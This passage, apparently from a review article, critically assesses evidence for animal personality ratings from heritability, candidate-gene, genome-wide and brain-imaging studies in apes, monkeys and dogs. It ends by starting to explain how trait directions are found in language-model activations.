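| Activity | Coded behavior | .51 | .11 |

All ten estimates fell, most by more than half. The estimates for coded behavior fell at least as far as those for ratings, so the keepers' opinions can't fully explain the drop. Living in the same zoo seems to make the animals themselves more alike. For coded Sociability, which is mostly grooming, differences between groups made up about half of the variation left in the fuller model.

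The lower figures are not necessarily right. If most of a zoo's bonobos belong to one family, the model has little information to separate the effect of the zoo from the effect of the family's genes, and it may attribute some of the genetic effect to the zoo. The figures are also unstable. The final model for Conscientiousness contained none of the extra factors, because they didn't improve it, yet the estimate still fell from .21 to .13.

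The heritability of trait ratings can also depend on how the animals were reared. In a study of 238 captive chimpanzees from two colonies, emotional traits were significantly heritable among apes raised by their mothers, but ratings of nursery-reared apes were largely independent of relatedness. Nursery rearing is a little like adoption in human studies, because it separates genetic relatives early in life. At Yerkes, staff took these infants from their mothers within 30 days of birth, usually because of poor care, injury or illness, and raised them with other infants until they were three.

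Maternal care may cause much of the family resemblance in ordinary groups. Alternatively, nursery rearing may disturb development so much that genetic differences become hard to see. The estimates for mother-reared apes would hold only under the second explanation. Distinguishing between the two would require studying unrelated infants raised by the same foster mother, or siblings raised by different mothers.

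Raters may also know who is related. A keeper who remembers a nervous mother may expect a nervous daughter and interpret the daughter's behavior accordingly. Staes and colleagues hid the animals' genotypes from the people who collected the ratings and observations, but zookeepers will still know which infant belongs to which female.

The marmoset ratings are a reason to take this possibility seriously. Inoue-Murayama and colleagues reported median heritabilities of .40 for Dominance, .62 for Sociability and .62 for Neuroticism. But the reliability of the Neuroticism score was only .50. If half of the variation in a score is random error, at most half of the variation can be inherited, so a heritability of .62 is impossible under the formula above. Either keepers' private impressions were more alike for related marmosets, or the estimate is too high. The second is quite likely, because the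 genetic models covered only 64 to 67 males.

Half-siblings who share only a father would provide a cleaner test, because they have different mothers and, where several males live in a group, keepers may not know which one is the father without a genetic test. If their ratings were as similar as those of half-siblings who share a mother, neither maternal care nor keepers' expectations would easily explain the resemblance.

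### A heritable rating can have the wrong name

Suppose researchers solved all these problems and found that a "boldness" rating had an h² of .3. The rating might still owe its heritability to something other than boldness. Imagine that raters are influenced equally by how boldly an animal behaves and by how large it is. The two are unrelated and vary equally, with a variance of 1 each. Boldness is not heritable at all, while body size has an h² of .6. Then:

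additive genetic variance of rating = 0 + .6 = .6

total variance of rating = 1 + 1 = 2

h² of rating = .6 / 2 = .3

The resulting heritability is higher than the median for Wilson and colleagues' chimpanzees, and it comes entirely from body size. The raters could agree perfectly. The rating would also be moderately valid, because it would correlate .71 with real boldness, but its heritability would not be evidence of its validity.

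Stereotypes about appearance are a particular problem here because appearance is highly heritable. Ratings based on such a stereotype would run in families, just as ratings of a real trait would.

In 2000, the psychologist Eric Turkheimer stated a more general version of this problem as the first law of behavior genetics, which says that all human behavioral traits are heritable. Twin studies have found that even divorce and the amount of television children watch are partly heritable. People differ genetically in many ways that affect their marriages, so divorce can be heritable without there being genes for divorce as such. If nearly everything measurable is heritable, finding that a rating is heritable does little to separate a good rating from a bad one.

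The bonobo ratings show that a rating can be heritable without closely matching the behavior its name suggests. The rated Agreeableness scale includes "sociable", "friendly" and "affectionate", and had an h² of .25 in the simple model and .11 in the fuller one. But in the 44 bonobos with both ratings and behavioral data, it correlated only .14 with the coded Sociability score. Rated Openness was also heritable, and it correlated .52 with coded Openness, which is based on play and on approaching puzzles.

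### Genetic correlations

The best reply to Turkheimer's point is that researchers can do more than estimate h². They can calculate the genetic correlation between a rating and an independent measure, which is the degree to which the same additive genetic differences go with both:

genetic correlation = additive genetic covariance of the two scores / √(V_A of first score × V_A of second score)

The information comes from comparing different measures across relatives. If one monkey's boldness rating predicts how boldly her half-sister behaves in a test, the rating and the test probably share some genetic basis. In the body-size example, the relatives of an animal rated as bold would be larger than average but no bolder, so we could detect the problem from the test.

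Fox and colleagues calculated the genetic correlations among the four scores they used to measure inhibition, which were activity and emotionality on each of two days. The correlations ranged from .45 to .89. Infant scores also predicted adult behavior. More than four years later on average, monkeys that had been inhibited as infants were more likely to refuse a treat from a person standing in front of the cage. The person did not know the monkeys' infant scores.

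Neither result validates a rating, because Fox and colleagues used only coded behavior and all four scores came from the same period of testing. However, the "Nervous" ratings that Capitanio and colleagues compared with cortisol come from the same program as Fox and colleagues' data. Researchers could use this large family tree to estimate the genetic correlation between an animal's rated nervousness and its relatives' later refusal of treats. A substantial correlation would be much stronger evidence for the rating than its heritability alone.

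If large animals approach a leopard more readily, body size could produce a genetic correlation between the rating and the behavior, so this test needs a second measure that does not share the suspected bias. A genetic correlation of zero would not prove the rating invalid, because a rating can track boldness through non-genetic differences, as it does in the example. The test also needs far more animals than estimating h² does, so most studies of apes are too small for it.

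### The vasopressin receptor gene

A candidate gene is a gene that researchers choose in advance because of what they know about its function. AVPR1A, which codes for a vasopressin receptor, was an attractive choice because, besides the findings in voles, researchers had linked variation near the gene to partner bonding, altruism, sibling conflict and creative dance in people. DupB, the stretch of DNA that many chimpanzees lack, lies next to the gene in a region that may affect how much receptor the body makes. It contains a repeated sequence called RS3.

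Hopkins, Donaldson and Young (2012), in *A polymorphic indel containing the RS3 microsatellite in the 5′ flanking region*, compared 53 Yerkes chimpanzees without DupB with 30 that had one copy. They made the loose prediction that the groups would differ on at least one of four rated traits. The groups did not differ overall on any of the four, but the difference between the sexes depended on whether the chimpanzees had DupB. Among those with a copy, males scored higher than females on Dominance and lower on Conscientiousness. Among those without it, the sexes did not differ significantly.

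The p-values were just below .03 and .05, and only 12 of the chimpanzees were males with a copy of DupB. The published statistics imply that the sex difference was about one standard deviation larger in chimpanzees with DupB. That is a very large effect for one gene, but with groups this small, an estimated difference below about .9 standard deviations would not have been significant. If the true effect was smaller than that, the estimate would have been either nonsignificant or too large.

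Latzman, Hopkins and colleagues (2014), in *Personality in Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, reported a similar pattern in 116 chimpanzees, using broader trait scores. The first study had already included 79 of these animals, and a real replication would have tested only the 37 new ones. The two studies also used the same questionnaire in the same colony. The average agreement between raters on a single item was only .26.

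This overlap affects much of the literature on the gene. Weiss, Wilson and Hopkins list eight other AVPR1A studies that drew on the same colony, whose outcomes include self-scratching and recognition of one's own reflection. Fewer separate groups of chimpanzees therefore support the link than the number of papers suggests. Latzman, Schapiro and Hopkins (2017), in *Triarchic Psychopathy Dimensions in Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, later added psychopathic traits to these outcomes, using 164 captive chimpanzees.

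Wilson and colleagues' failure to find the sex difference matters more, because their chimpanzees came from elsewhere. Their best estimates were in the same direction as the original result but only about a fifth as large, at .22 standard deviations for Dominance and .16 for Conscientiousness. The 95 percent intervals extended to about .9 in the original direction, so the data are compatible with no effect or a modest one, but hardly with the effect Hopkins and colleagues reported.

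A follow-up analysis complicates this conclusion. Wilson and colleagues repeated the test in the 77 chimpanzees of a single sanctuary, where one group of people had done all the ratings, and used the earlier study's version of Conscientiousness. The difference in the sex gap was .93, almost exactly the original size, although it was not significant (p = .086). Perhaps different raters at the other ten institutions had obscured a real effect. But this was one of several follow-up analyses, and a sample of 77 is no less prone to chance results than the original 83. The evidence is too weak to base a theory on the gene until the effect has been tested in a new sample with a single planned test, which could settle the matter.

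### Bonobos and marmosets

All bonobos have DupB, so Staes and colleagues compared versions of RS3 that differed in length. They found 11 versions, and the longest had only 26 more DNA letters than the shortest. They divided the animals into those with two long copies and those with at least one short copy. Two of the ten traits they tested were linked to this difference. Bonobos with two long copies had higher ratings for Attentiveness (p = .049) and lower scores for coded Openness (p = .017).

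If the gene had no effect on any of ten independent traits, the chance of at least one significant result would still be 40 percent, and the chance of two or more would be about 9 percent. Neither p-value would remain significant after correction for ten tests. Rated Openness was not significantly associated with the gene, even though it correlated .52 with coded Openness and the rated sample was more than twice as large. Staes and colleagues acknowledge that their Openness result may be a false positive.

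They regard the Attentiveness result as support for the chimpanzee findings because Attentiveness overlaps with chimpanzee Conscientiousness. But only two items from the Conscientiousness scale that Hopkins and colleagues used, "clumsy" and "disorganized", appear in bonobo Attentiveness. Eight appear in bonobo Conscientiousness, including "aggressive", "impulsive" and "reckless". Bonobo Conscientiousness is therefore the closer match, and it showed no significant link with the gene (p = .23). The chimpanzee studies also did not predict an effect on Attentiveness in particular, so calling this a replication overstates the result.

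Inoue-Murayama and colleagues found that male marmosets with at least one short version of the gene had lower Neuroticism. Earlier studies had associated the long version with sociable and socially appropriate behavior, so the direction of this result was unexpected. The variable part of the gene lies in a different place in marmosets, which may change its effect. The difference was about one standard deviation, but the comparison group had only 12 males. An effect that large would explain roughly 14 percent of the variation in Neuroticism. Inoue-Murayama and colleagues note that many genes with very small effects influence personality, and they warn that their genetic results may be false positives.

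Weiss, Wilson and Hopkins returned to the Yerkes chimpanzees with a more specific prediction than the earlier ones. They expected chimpanzees to score highest on autistic traits if they both lacked DupB and had grown up without their mothers. The combined effect went in the opposite direction. Chimpanzees without DupB did score somewhat higher overall, but the interval for that difference just included zero.

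Some of these studies have linked the gene to Dominance and Conscientiousness in one sex, and others to Extraversion, Attentiveness or Neuroticism. Researchers have been able to fit each result to the idea of a gene for sociability because each has some connection to social behavior, but that idea doesn't predict which of these traits the gene should affect. The gene may well affect primate behavior, as vasopressin affects behavior in hamsters, but at present it provides almost no support for any particular trait rating.

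### From candidate genes to genome-wide studies

Candidate genes for human traits have a similar history. In 2012, Chabris and colleagues retested 12 gene variants that earlier papers had linked to general intelligence, using three samples with almost 10,000 people in total. They expected 10 to 15 significant results from 32 tests if the original links were real, but they found one. They titled the paper *Most Reported Genetic Associations with General Intelligence Are Probably False Positives*.

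The likely reason is that single genes have tiny effects on complex traits. If a variant explains 0.1 percent of the variation in a rating, a study would need about 7,900 subjects for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. With 83 chimpanzees, the chance is about 6 percent, barely above the 5 percent chance of a significant result when the variant has no effect. Most of the links such studies report will then be false, even if the gene was a sensible choice.

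Human geneticists have largely moved to genome-wide studies, which test markers across all the chromosomes and use a much stricter threshold for significance. Wilson and colleagues argue that well-chosen candidate genes remain useful for chimpanzees, because nobody could collect a large enough sample for a genome-wide study. They are right about the sample size, but that doesn't make small candidate-gene studies more reliable. It may be impossible to identify the genes behind ape personality ratings with the animals available.

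Dogs are better suited to this research, partly because members of one breed share long stretches of DNA, so researchers need fewer markers and fewer animals than in human studies. *GWAS for behavioral traits in golden retrievers* (Alex, Gennotte et al., 2025) examined 1,187 dogs at 468,649 markers. The dogs' owners completed a 73-item questionnaire that scores 14 traits, such as trainability, touch sensitivity and fear of strangers. Because each owner rated their own pet, related dogs usually had different raters and different homes, which removes much of the confounding in zoo studies.

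Alex and colleagues found 12 regions of the dog genome with a significant link to a trait and nine more that came close to significance. With 14 traits and a 5 percent risk of a false positive for each, chance alone should produce a false positive for fewer than one trait on average. The researchers also estimated heritability from the DNA the dogs shared instead of from a family tree. The estimates ranged from about .05 for trainability to about .69, with non-social fear, such as fear of loud noises and traffic, at .66. Some estimates had standard errors above .13, even with more than a thousand dogs.

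The study gives less evidence that the traits are named correctly. One region that Alex and colleagues linked to fear of other dogs contains three genes that an earlier study of many breeds had linked to aggression toward the owner, energy level and excitability. Earlier research had also linked a gene near their marker for fear of noises and objects to separation problems. Some regions recur across studies, which suggests that they affect behavior or owners' opinions of it, but the studies link them to different traits.

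The comparison with people has a similar weakness. Of the 18 genes closest to the markers, 12 were also linked to human psychiatric, temperamental or cognitive traits. The gene nearest the marker for aggression toward other dogs, for example, is linked to intelligence, education and depression in people. But human studies have found so many associations that quite a few randomly chosen genes would probably match at least one trait in such broad categories. Fox and colleagues did compare their macaque results with random genes. They found that genes for human neuroticism and depression were more strongly linked to infant inhibition than random genes were. Genes for anxiety disorders were not, although one might have expected them to fit best.

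### Size and coat in the dog studies

The body-size example has a possible real counterpart in golden retrievers. The region linked to their energy level contains 13 genes, including IGF1, which has a major influence on a dog's size. Another gene lies closer to the strongest marker, so size may be irrelevant. But small retrievers may really be more energetic than large ones, or owners may only perceive them that way, and the genetic link would look the same in both cases.

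Alex and colleagues also recall a genome-wide study of many breeds that linked a gene called FGF5 to being "focused in distracting situations". The study's researchers dismissed the link as false because it came from a difference in focus scores between dogs with different types of fur. This was easy to spot because the gene was already known to affect fur. If it had affected a less familiar feature of a dog's appearance, the researchers might have published it as a gene for concentration.

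Studying one breed reduces this problem but does not remove it. *The Genetic Architecture of Behavior in the German Shepherd Dog* (Marinescu, Svartberg and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 373 German Shepherds that trained raters had scored in a standard Swedish test. The dogs fell into two genetic groups, one bred mainly for work and the other for shows. The working dogs scored higher on boldness and on every narrower trait except aggressiveness. The region of the genome that differed most between the two groups contained genes for coat color.

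In such a sample, a coat-color gene will correlate with boldness even if it has no effect on behavior, because breeders have selected for both. Marinescu and colleagues therefore adjusted for the two groups and also analyzed each group separately. Their strongest links included a region around TCF4, a gene repeatedly tied to neuroticism in people. Neuroticism is roughly the opposite of boldness, so this is a more specific match than a link to education would be. But the adjustment cannot correct for the raters' expectations within a group. Show dogs also have a distinctive sloping back, so an experienced rater can often tell the two types apart before the test begins.

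Swedish assessors have given more than a hundred thousand dogs the same test, which could provide a much better check of ratings than any single gene. Researchers could ask owners to rate some of these dogs at home and see whether an owner's rating of one dog predicts the test score of its half-sibling, in another household and with a different rater. If the link remained after adjusting for size, coat and breeding line, it would be hard to explain by a stereotype.

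## Brain structure and activity

Genes that affect how boldly a dog or a macaque behaves do so mostly by acting on its brain, so a brain scan measures something closer to behavior than a family tree does. A scan can also show where in the brain two animals differ, which a hormone level cannot. But scanning is slow and expensive, so samples are small, and each scan contains so many measurements that some will correlate with almost any rating by chance.

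### What the scans measure

Gray matter contains the cell bodies of neurons and most of the connections between them. To measure its volume, researchers take a still image of the brain with MRI. Software labels each voxel, a small cube of the image, as gray matter, white matter or fluid. It then fits every brain to one template and records how far it had to stretch or shrink each area, so that researchers can compare the same area in different animals. The result describes anatomy, which changes slowly, and does not measure brain activity during the scan.

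Positron emission tomography (PET) can measure how much glucose each part of the brain uses. Researchers inject a radioactive form of glucose called FDG, which active brain cells take up over about 30 minutes and then retain. A monkey can spend those 30 minutes awake in a cage, and the researchers anesthetize and scan it afterward. The image shows total uptake over the half hour, so it can't distinguish a brief fright from steady vigilance.

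Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen, which rises in a brain region within seconds of the region becoming more active. It is much faster than PET, but the animal has to be in the scanner during the activity being measured. Dogs need weeks or months of training to lie still in the noise. The signal has no natural zero, so researchers usually report the difference between two conditions, such as a cue that predicts food and one that doesn't. In a resting or anesthetized animal, they can instead measure how closely the activity of two regions rises and falls together, which they call functional connectivity.

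### Gray matter in chimpanzees

In 2010, Blatchley and Hopkins linked the subgenual cingulate, a small area on the inner surface of the frontal lobe that helps regulate mood, to ratings of Dominance and Conscientiousness in chimpanzees. A later study of 107 captive chimpanzees examined other parts of the frontal cortex. Those rated higher on Extraversion and Openness had more gray matter in the anterior cingulate on both sides of the brain. Those rated higher on Dominance had more gray matter in the left anterior cingulate and the right prefrontal cortex. Both studies linked Dominance to neighboring areas, which is mildly encouraging, but few captive chimpanzees have had brain scans and the samples probably overlap.

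Hopkins, Mulholland and Latzman (2023), in *Characterizing the personality and gray matter volume of chimpanzees*, searched the whole brain and also compared keepers' ratings of 189 chimpanzees with performance on two tests of joint attention, the ability to follow someone else's gaze or pointing. In one test, an experimenter called the chimpanzee's name while pointing at one of two plastic pipes on the cage, and the chimpanzee scored a point for looking at the correct pipe. In the other, the experimenter looked at something behind the chimpanzee, then also pointed and called if it didn't turn around.

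Chimpanzees rated higher on Extraversion did better on both tests (r = .37 and .19, after adjustment for age, sex and rearing). These correlations support the rating even without the scans, because the tests counted defined responses. Chimpanzees with above-average joint attention were also rated higher on Intellect, so the link was not entirely specific to Extraversion.

Hopkins and colleagues also estimated the genetic correlation between Extraversion and joint attention at .68 (standard error .33, p = .06). The true value could be near zero, or high enough that the same genetic differences account for both scores. The estimate for Dominance was −.14, which is consistent with a link specific to Extraversion, but the errors are so large that the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance.

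The researchers also had brain scans for 155 of the chimpanzees. In a conjunction analysis, they mapped where gray-matter volume correlated with joint attention and where it correlated with Extraversion, then kept only the areas that appeared on both maps. Five areas remained, including part of the right temporal lobe and the inferior frontal gyrus on both sides. Hopkins and colleagues note that all five belong to a network involved in social behavior, though inferring a trait from a region's usual function has its own problems.

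A spot on the Extraversion map might correlate with anything that influences keepers' impressions, such as an animal's size. The conjunction includes only spots that also correlate with performance on a test that didn't depend on the keepers' opinions.

However, each map used a threshold of p < .01 with no correction for the number of places tested. Out of every 100,000 voxels, about 1,000 would pass that threshold by chance. If the two scores were unrelated, only about 10 would pass on both maps. But Extraversion and joint attention correlate in these chimpanzees, so gray matter that matches one score by chance is more likely to match the other. If they correlate about .35, roughly 50 voxels in 100,000 would pass on both maps. Those voxels would also tend to form clumps that look like brain regions, because neighboring voxels have similar values and the software's blurring makes them more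 similar.

A strict threshold, however, would probably miss most real links between a rating and the size of a brain area. With 155 animals, a correlation of about .21 is enough for p < .01, but a threshold that allowed for 100,000 separate tests would require about .39, and few links are likely to be that strong. Choosing a region in advance avoids this dilemma, and the earlier study had already suggested the anterior cingulate for Extraversion. The anterior cingulate is not among the five shared areas, so the earlier result was not replicated. It was not contradicted either, because the conjunction removes any area that is unrelated to joint attention.

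Age could also explain some of the overlap. Hopkins and colleagues adjusted the brain maps for sex, scanner and rearing, but not for age, which they did adjust for in the behavioral analysis. If older chimpanzees are less outgoing and less attentive and have less gray matter, all three measures would correlate even among chimpanzees with the same temperament.

### Anxious temperament in rhesus monkeys

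Researchers at the University of Wisconsin have scanned far more animals, including 592 young rhesus monkeys in one study. Their program concerns "anxious temperament", which sounds like a trait that someone has rated. Fox, Shelton and colleagues (2008), in *Trait-Like Brain Activity during Adolescence Predicts Anxious Temperament in Primates*, explain how they calculate the score. They put a monkey alone in an unfamiliar cage for 30 minutes and, on another day, expose it to a person who stands in profile and avoids eye contact. Monkeys often freeze in front of this "human intruder". The anxious-temperament score is the average of four standardized measurements:

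- time spent freezing in front of the intruder
- cortisol after the intruder test
- lack of "coo" calls while alone
- cortisol after the time alone

The score combines coded behavior with cortisol and includes no ratings, so a correlation between it and brain activity is not evidence of whether raters judge monkeys accurately. Such a correlation also shouldn't be counted as brain evidence alongside the cortisol studies, because cortisol makes up half of the score. The research program is relevant to ratings only if a rating predicts the score or one of its parts.

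Fox and colleagues scanned 35 monkeys, selected from 116 for consistently high, medium or low levels of freezing. Monkeys with higher scores used more glucose in part of the right amygdala, a region involved in detecting threats, during both stressful tests. The scores were fairly stable, with a correlation of .53 over about four months. High-scoring monkeys also had more active amygdalas in their home cages, with or without a companion. This makes it less likely that the scans recorded only a passing reaction to the intruder, although the home-cage analysis used a looser, uncorrected statistical threshold.

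The four measurements correlated only weakly with one another. The strongest correlation, between freezing and fewer calls, was .33, and the others were at most about .25. These correlations imply that the score's internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) is at most about .59, which is low for a measure of a single trait. Yet the average of the four measurements predicted amygdala activity better than any one of them did. Perhaps the amygdala contributes to each response separately. If so, a monkey with an active amygdala might freeze, fall silent or release cortisol, and a rater who looked only for freezing would miss the other two responses.

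For the study of 592 monkeys, NeuroVault's *Intergenerational neural mediators of early-life anxious temperament* (2018) lists similar measures to compare with the scans, namely behavior during the intruder test and cortisol after it. Monkeys with more anxious responses again had higher metabolism in the central amygdala and in the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a nearby region with similar connections. Brain volume was highly heritable, but metabolism, not volume, accounted for part of the inherited risk of an anxious temperament. This is a reason to be cautious about the chimpanzee studies, which measured only volume.

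Newer work from this line of research examines how early these differences appear. *The Development of Trait Anxiety in Nonhuman Primates* (2026) followed 35 infant monkeys through their first year and tested them at five ages, with brain scans at similar times. The first results cover behavior, and the brain results have not yet been reported.

### A nervousness rating, freezing and the amygdala

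The California program that produced the "Nervous" ratings of infant macaques has tested whether those ratings predict later brain activity. *Rhesus infant nervous temperament predicts peri-adolescent central amygdala metabolism & behavioral inhibition* (Holley, Campos and colleagues, 2024) studied 18 females that a technician had rated at three to four months of age. At two to three years, each monkey received an injection of FDG, spent 30 minutes with the human intruder and then had a PET scan.

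Software measured the freezing by comparing successive video frames and counting any stretch of at least three seconds without movement. Its agreement with the majority judgment of three human observers (.73) was almost as high as the observers' agreement with one another (.77), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Monkeys that the technician had rated as more nervous in infancy spent more time freezing (r = .50). Monkeys that froze more had higher metabolism in the central amygdala (r = .48). Coded scores of infant inhibition were not significantly related to metabolism there (r = .32).

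The link between the rating and later freezing is the best evidence so far that the technicians noticed a lasting trait. A bad day at four months is unlikely to explain freezing more than two years later, whereas both measures in the cortisol study came from the same stressful day. Software counted the freezing, so the technician's opinion could not affect the count.

The size of the correlation is less trustworthy. With 18 monkeys, a correlation must reach .47 to be significant, so .50 is barely significant, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about .04 to .78. The researchers had planned to test inhibition and added the ratings as an exploratory analysis, comparing four of them with three measures of freezing. Freezing correlates only about .6 between tests six months apart. If the rating has a reliability of .5, correcting for unreliability in both measures raises the correlation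 from .50 to about .91. An infant's temperament is unlikely to determine her later behavior that closely, so the observed correlation is probably too high.

Holley and colleagues say in their title that nervous temperament predicts central amygdala metabolism as well as behavior. But the abstract mentions only the link between the rating and behavior, and the written results don't report a correlation between the rating and metabolism. Nervous infants grow up to freeze more, and monkeys that freeze more have more active amygdalas. These two findings don't show that nervous infants grow up to have more active amygdalas, because two variables that each correlate with a third need not correlate with each other.

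Suppose a monkey's freezing depends equally on two unrelated things, a nervous temperament and a bad experience with people. If the rating measures only temperament and amygdala metabolism reflects only the bad experience, the rating and the metabolism would each correlate .71 with freezing but zero with each other.

In general, if A is the rating, B is freezing and C is metabolism, the two known correlations only set limits on the third:

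lowest and highest r(AC) = r(AB) × r(BC) ± √((1 − r(AB)²) × (1 − r(BC)²))

With correlations of .50 and .48, the correlation between the rating and the amygdala could be anywhere from −.52 to almost 1.00. The results for freezing therefore allow a strong link between the two, no link, or a moderate link in the opposite direction. If the rating and the amygdala were connected only through freezing, their correlation would be .50 × .48, or .24. A study of 18 monkeys would have about a 16 percent chance of detecting a correlation of that size, and an adequate study would need roughly 135 monkeys.

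The claim in the title may still be right, but it needs its own correlation and confidence interval. So does any claim that the rating predicts the amygdala better than coded inhibition does. The interval for inhibition runs from about −.17 to .69, so inhibition could easily be as closely related to the amygdala as freezing is.

The link between freezing and the amygdala has stronger support. Holley and colleagues predicted it from the Wisconsin studies and found it in monkeys raised in large outdoor groups, whereas the Wisconsin monkeys were raised in small indoor ones. Researchers therefore have good reason to look at the amygdala when they test nervousness ratings.

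### Brain activity in dogs

*One pair of hands is not like another* (Cook, Spivak and Berns, 2014) was the first study to connect owners' or handlers' ratings of dogs with functional MRI. It looked at the caudate, a region that responds to expected rewards. The researchers trained 13 dogs to lie still in a scanner while watching hand signals. One signal meant a piece of hot dog was coming, and the other meant it wasn't. The signals came in turn from a familiar handler, a stranger and a computer screen. One dog moved too much, leaving 12 for the analysis.

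The handlers completed a standard questionnaire with 14 scales, which the researchers combined into four factors. The first factor consisted mainly of aggression toward dogs and people. In less aggressive dogs, the caudate responded more to the promise of food when the familiar handler gave the signal, while in more aggressive dogs it responded more when the signal came from the stranger or the screen (interaction p < .001).

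Cook and colleagues had instead expected the strongest response to the handler, but without the temperament factors in the analysis, who gave the signal made no significant difference. They suggest that aggressive dogs find strangers more arousing, which makes a stranger's signal more noticeable. That is plausible, but a weaker response to strangers would have been just as easy to explain, since an aggressive dog might be too tense to think about food. None of the dogs was particularly aggressive. The analysis used 12 brain measurements from each dog but only one aggression score, so the evidence about aggression still comes from 12 animals.

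In the same study, the caudate response also interacted with a factor that consisted mostly of trainability, again with p < .001. Cook and colleagues set this result aside, partly because the handlers' trainability ratings did not match the researchers' own assessments of the dogs. Two of the three researchers had extensive experience training animals, so they may well have been right. But a rating they considered inaccurate still passed the same brain test as the aggression rating, so passing the test in a sample of this size can't be strong evidence that a rating is valid.

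*Network analysis reveals abnormal functional brain circuitry in anxious dogs* (Xu, Christiaen et al., 2023) measured functional connectivity in dogs under anesthesia. Among 13 anxious pet dogs, those whose owners rated them as more fearful of strangers had stronger functional connectivity between the amygdala and the rest of the brain (r = .59, p = .049). Because the dogs were unconscious, momentary fear of the scanner can't explain this result, although anesthesia itself alters brain activity.

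The direction makes sense, but Xu and colleagues tested many correlations. Comparing three connectivity measures in five brain regions with 13 behavior scales gives at least 195. About ten of these should reach p < .05 by chance, and they report about nine. They corrected for the number of tests only when they analyzed connections between pairs of regions. Their strongest result was a correlation of .95 between frontal-lobe connectivity and aggression toward familiar dogs. Only eight dogs had a score for that scale, and six of them scored either 0 or .5. Two noisy measures should almost never correlate at .95, even when the underlying traits are identical.

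The study also compared the patients with 25 healthy dogs and found differences in the amygdala's connections. But the healthy dogs were all laboratory beagles that lived in groups, while the patients were pets of various breeds, about half of them from shelters. Breed, housing or early experience, rather than anxiety, could have produced the differences.

In *Functional MRI in Awake Dogs Predicts Suitability for Assistance Work* (2017), Berns, Brooks and colleagues scanned 49 dogs near the start of their training to help people with disabilities. Of the 43 dogs whose outcomes were later known, 33 graduated and 10 failed for behavioral reasons. Dogs with a stronger caudate response to a signal promising food were more likely to graduate, whoever gave the signal. Dogs were more likely to fail if a stranger's signals produced strong responses in both the amygdala and a region that responds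 to faces.

The study allows a rare comparison of brain scans with ratings, because trainers had also scored each dog's responsiveness from 1 to 6. Berns and colleagues measured accuracy as the probability that a model would rank a randomly chosen graduate above a randomly chosen dog that failed, where .5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sex and trainer's rating | .85 |
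| Sex and brain responses | .91 |
| Sex, trainer's rating and brain responses | .94 |
| Sex and brain responses, tested on dogs left out of the fit | .80 |

The first three figures come from models fitted and tested on the same dogs, which favors models with more terms. Only the last figure estimates how well the scan would work on new dogs, and even that is probably optimistic, because the researchers used all 43 dogs to choose the model. They give no equivalent figure for the trainer's rating, so the scans may be no better than that rating, which costs almost nothing.

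The rating has a different weakness that the scans don't share. Trainers gave it about halfway through the formal training, and a trainer with a low opinion of a dog may also influence whether it graduates. Berns and colleagues did not report whether the brain responses correlated with the rating, so the study shows that both can help predict graduation, but not whether they reflect the same trait.

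### What large human samples imply

Researchers have scanned far more people than animals, and the links they have found between personality and the brain are inconsistent. *Widespread associations between trait conscientiousness and thickness of brain cortical regions* (Lewis, Dickie and colleagues, 2018) reviews studies with at least 100 participants. One study of 1,050 people linked neuroticism to a larger amygdala, but several others did not. A study of 116 people linked extraversion to part of the frontal lobe, but larger studies did not. Two studies, of 227 and 364 people, found no link between gray matter and any of the five main personality traits in analyses that combined men and women.

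Lewis and colleagues then examined 578 Scottish adults with an average age of 73, who had rated their own personalities. Conscientious people had a thicker cortex in several regions. Adjusting for smoking and signs of bodily wear and tear weakened this link by up to 30 percent, but the reduction was not statistically significant. No other trait was related to cortical thickness, and no trait was related to gray-matter volume. It is surprising that a link between extraversion and gray-matter volume appeared in 155 captive chimpanzees but not in this larger human sample, even though elderly Scots and captive chimpanzees differ in many ways.

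Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) state their main conclusion in their title, *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*. The need for such large samples implies that the typical correlations are very small. A sample of 2,000 has an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of .06 in a single test, or one of about .13 after correction for 100,000 tests. The next table shows what correlations the samples in the animal studies could detect in a single test at the 5 percent level.

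| Sample | Smallest significant r | r detectable 80% of the time | Chance of detecting a true r of .1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 anxious dogs | .55 | .71 | 6% |
| 18 rhesus monkeys | .47 | .62 | 7% |
| 43 assistance dogs | .30 | .42 | 10% |
| 155 chimpanzees | .16 | .22 | 24% |

If the true correlation is .1, studies with the smaller samples will detect it barely more often than they would produce a false positive if there were no correlation. Any significant correlation found in a study of 18 animals will be more than four times too large, and about one time in seven it will have the wrong sign. The sample of 155 chimpanzees is less prone to these errors, but only when testing a single region chosen in advance.

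The true correlations in animals may be larger than .1. Marek and colleagues examined searches across the brain for links to ordinary differences in cognition or psychiatric symptoms. *An emerging field with bright prospects*, a 2023 editorial on personality neuroscience, argues that other kinds of imaging study don't always need such large samples. *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies* (Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues, 2024) likewise emphasizes that design matters as well as sample size. The monkey studies have some advantages in design, because the researchers chose the amygdala in advance, scanned its activity during a threat and deliberately included animals with a wide range of scores. The link between freezing and the amygdala has appeared at two centers. But the freezing happened during the scan, and a rating from two years earlier will probably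 have a weaker link to the same activity.

Connectivity studies like the one on anxious dogs face additional problems. *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat an earlier study in people. It recommends caution about testing the whole brain at once, though it does not conclude that personality and connectivity are unrelated. It also notes that functional MRI measures often have poor reliability when researchers scan the same person twice. Poor reliability further weakens any correlation with a rating, as it does with a single cortisol sample.

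Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, reply to Marek and colleagues that a model combining signals from many brain regions can replicate with fewer people than testing each voxel separately. This is a good reason to build such models for rated animals, provided researchers test each model on animals they did not use to build it. Of these animal studies, only the one on assistance dogs tested a model this way, and it predicted whether a dog would graduate, not its ratings.

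## How trait directions are found in language models

Researchers can record a language model's activations for thousands of responses in a day, so small samples are much less of a problem than in brain scans of animals. Chance correlations are a bigger problem, because a single response can involve millions of activations. Researchers have mostly avoided them by using a fixed procedure to reduce the activations to one direction per trait.

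### Activations and layers

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which changes every token's list using information from that token and the ones before it. The final layer's output gives the probability of each possible next token. The activations in these studies are the lists after a given layer.

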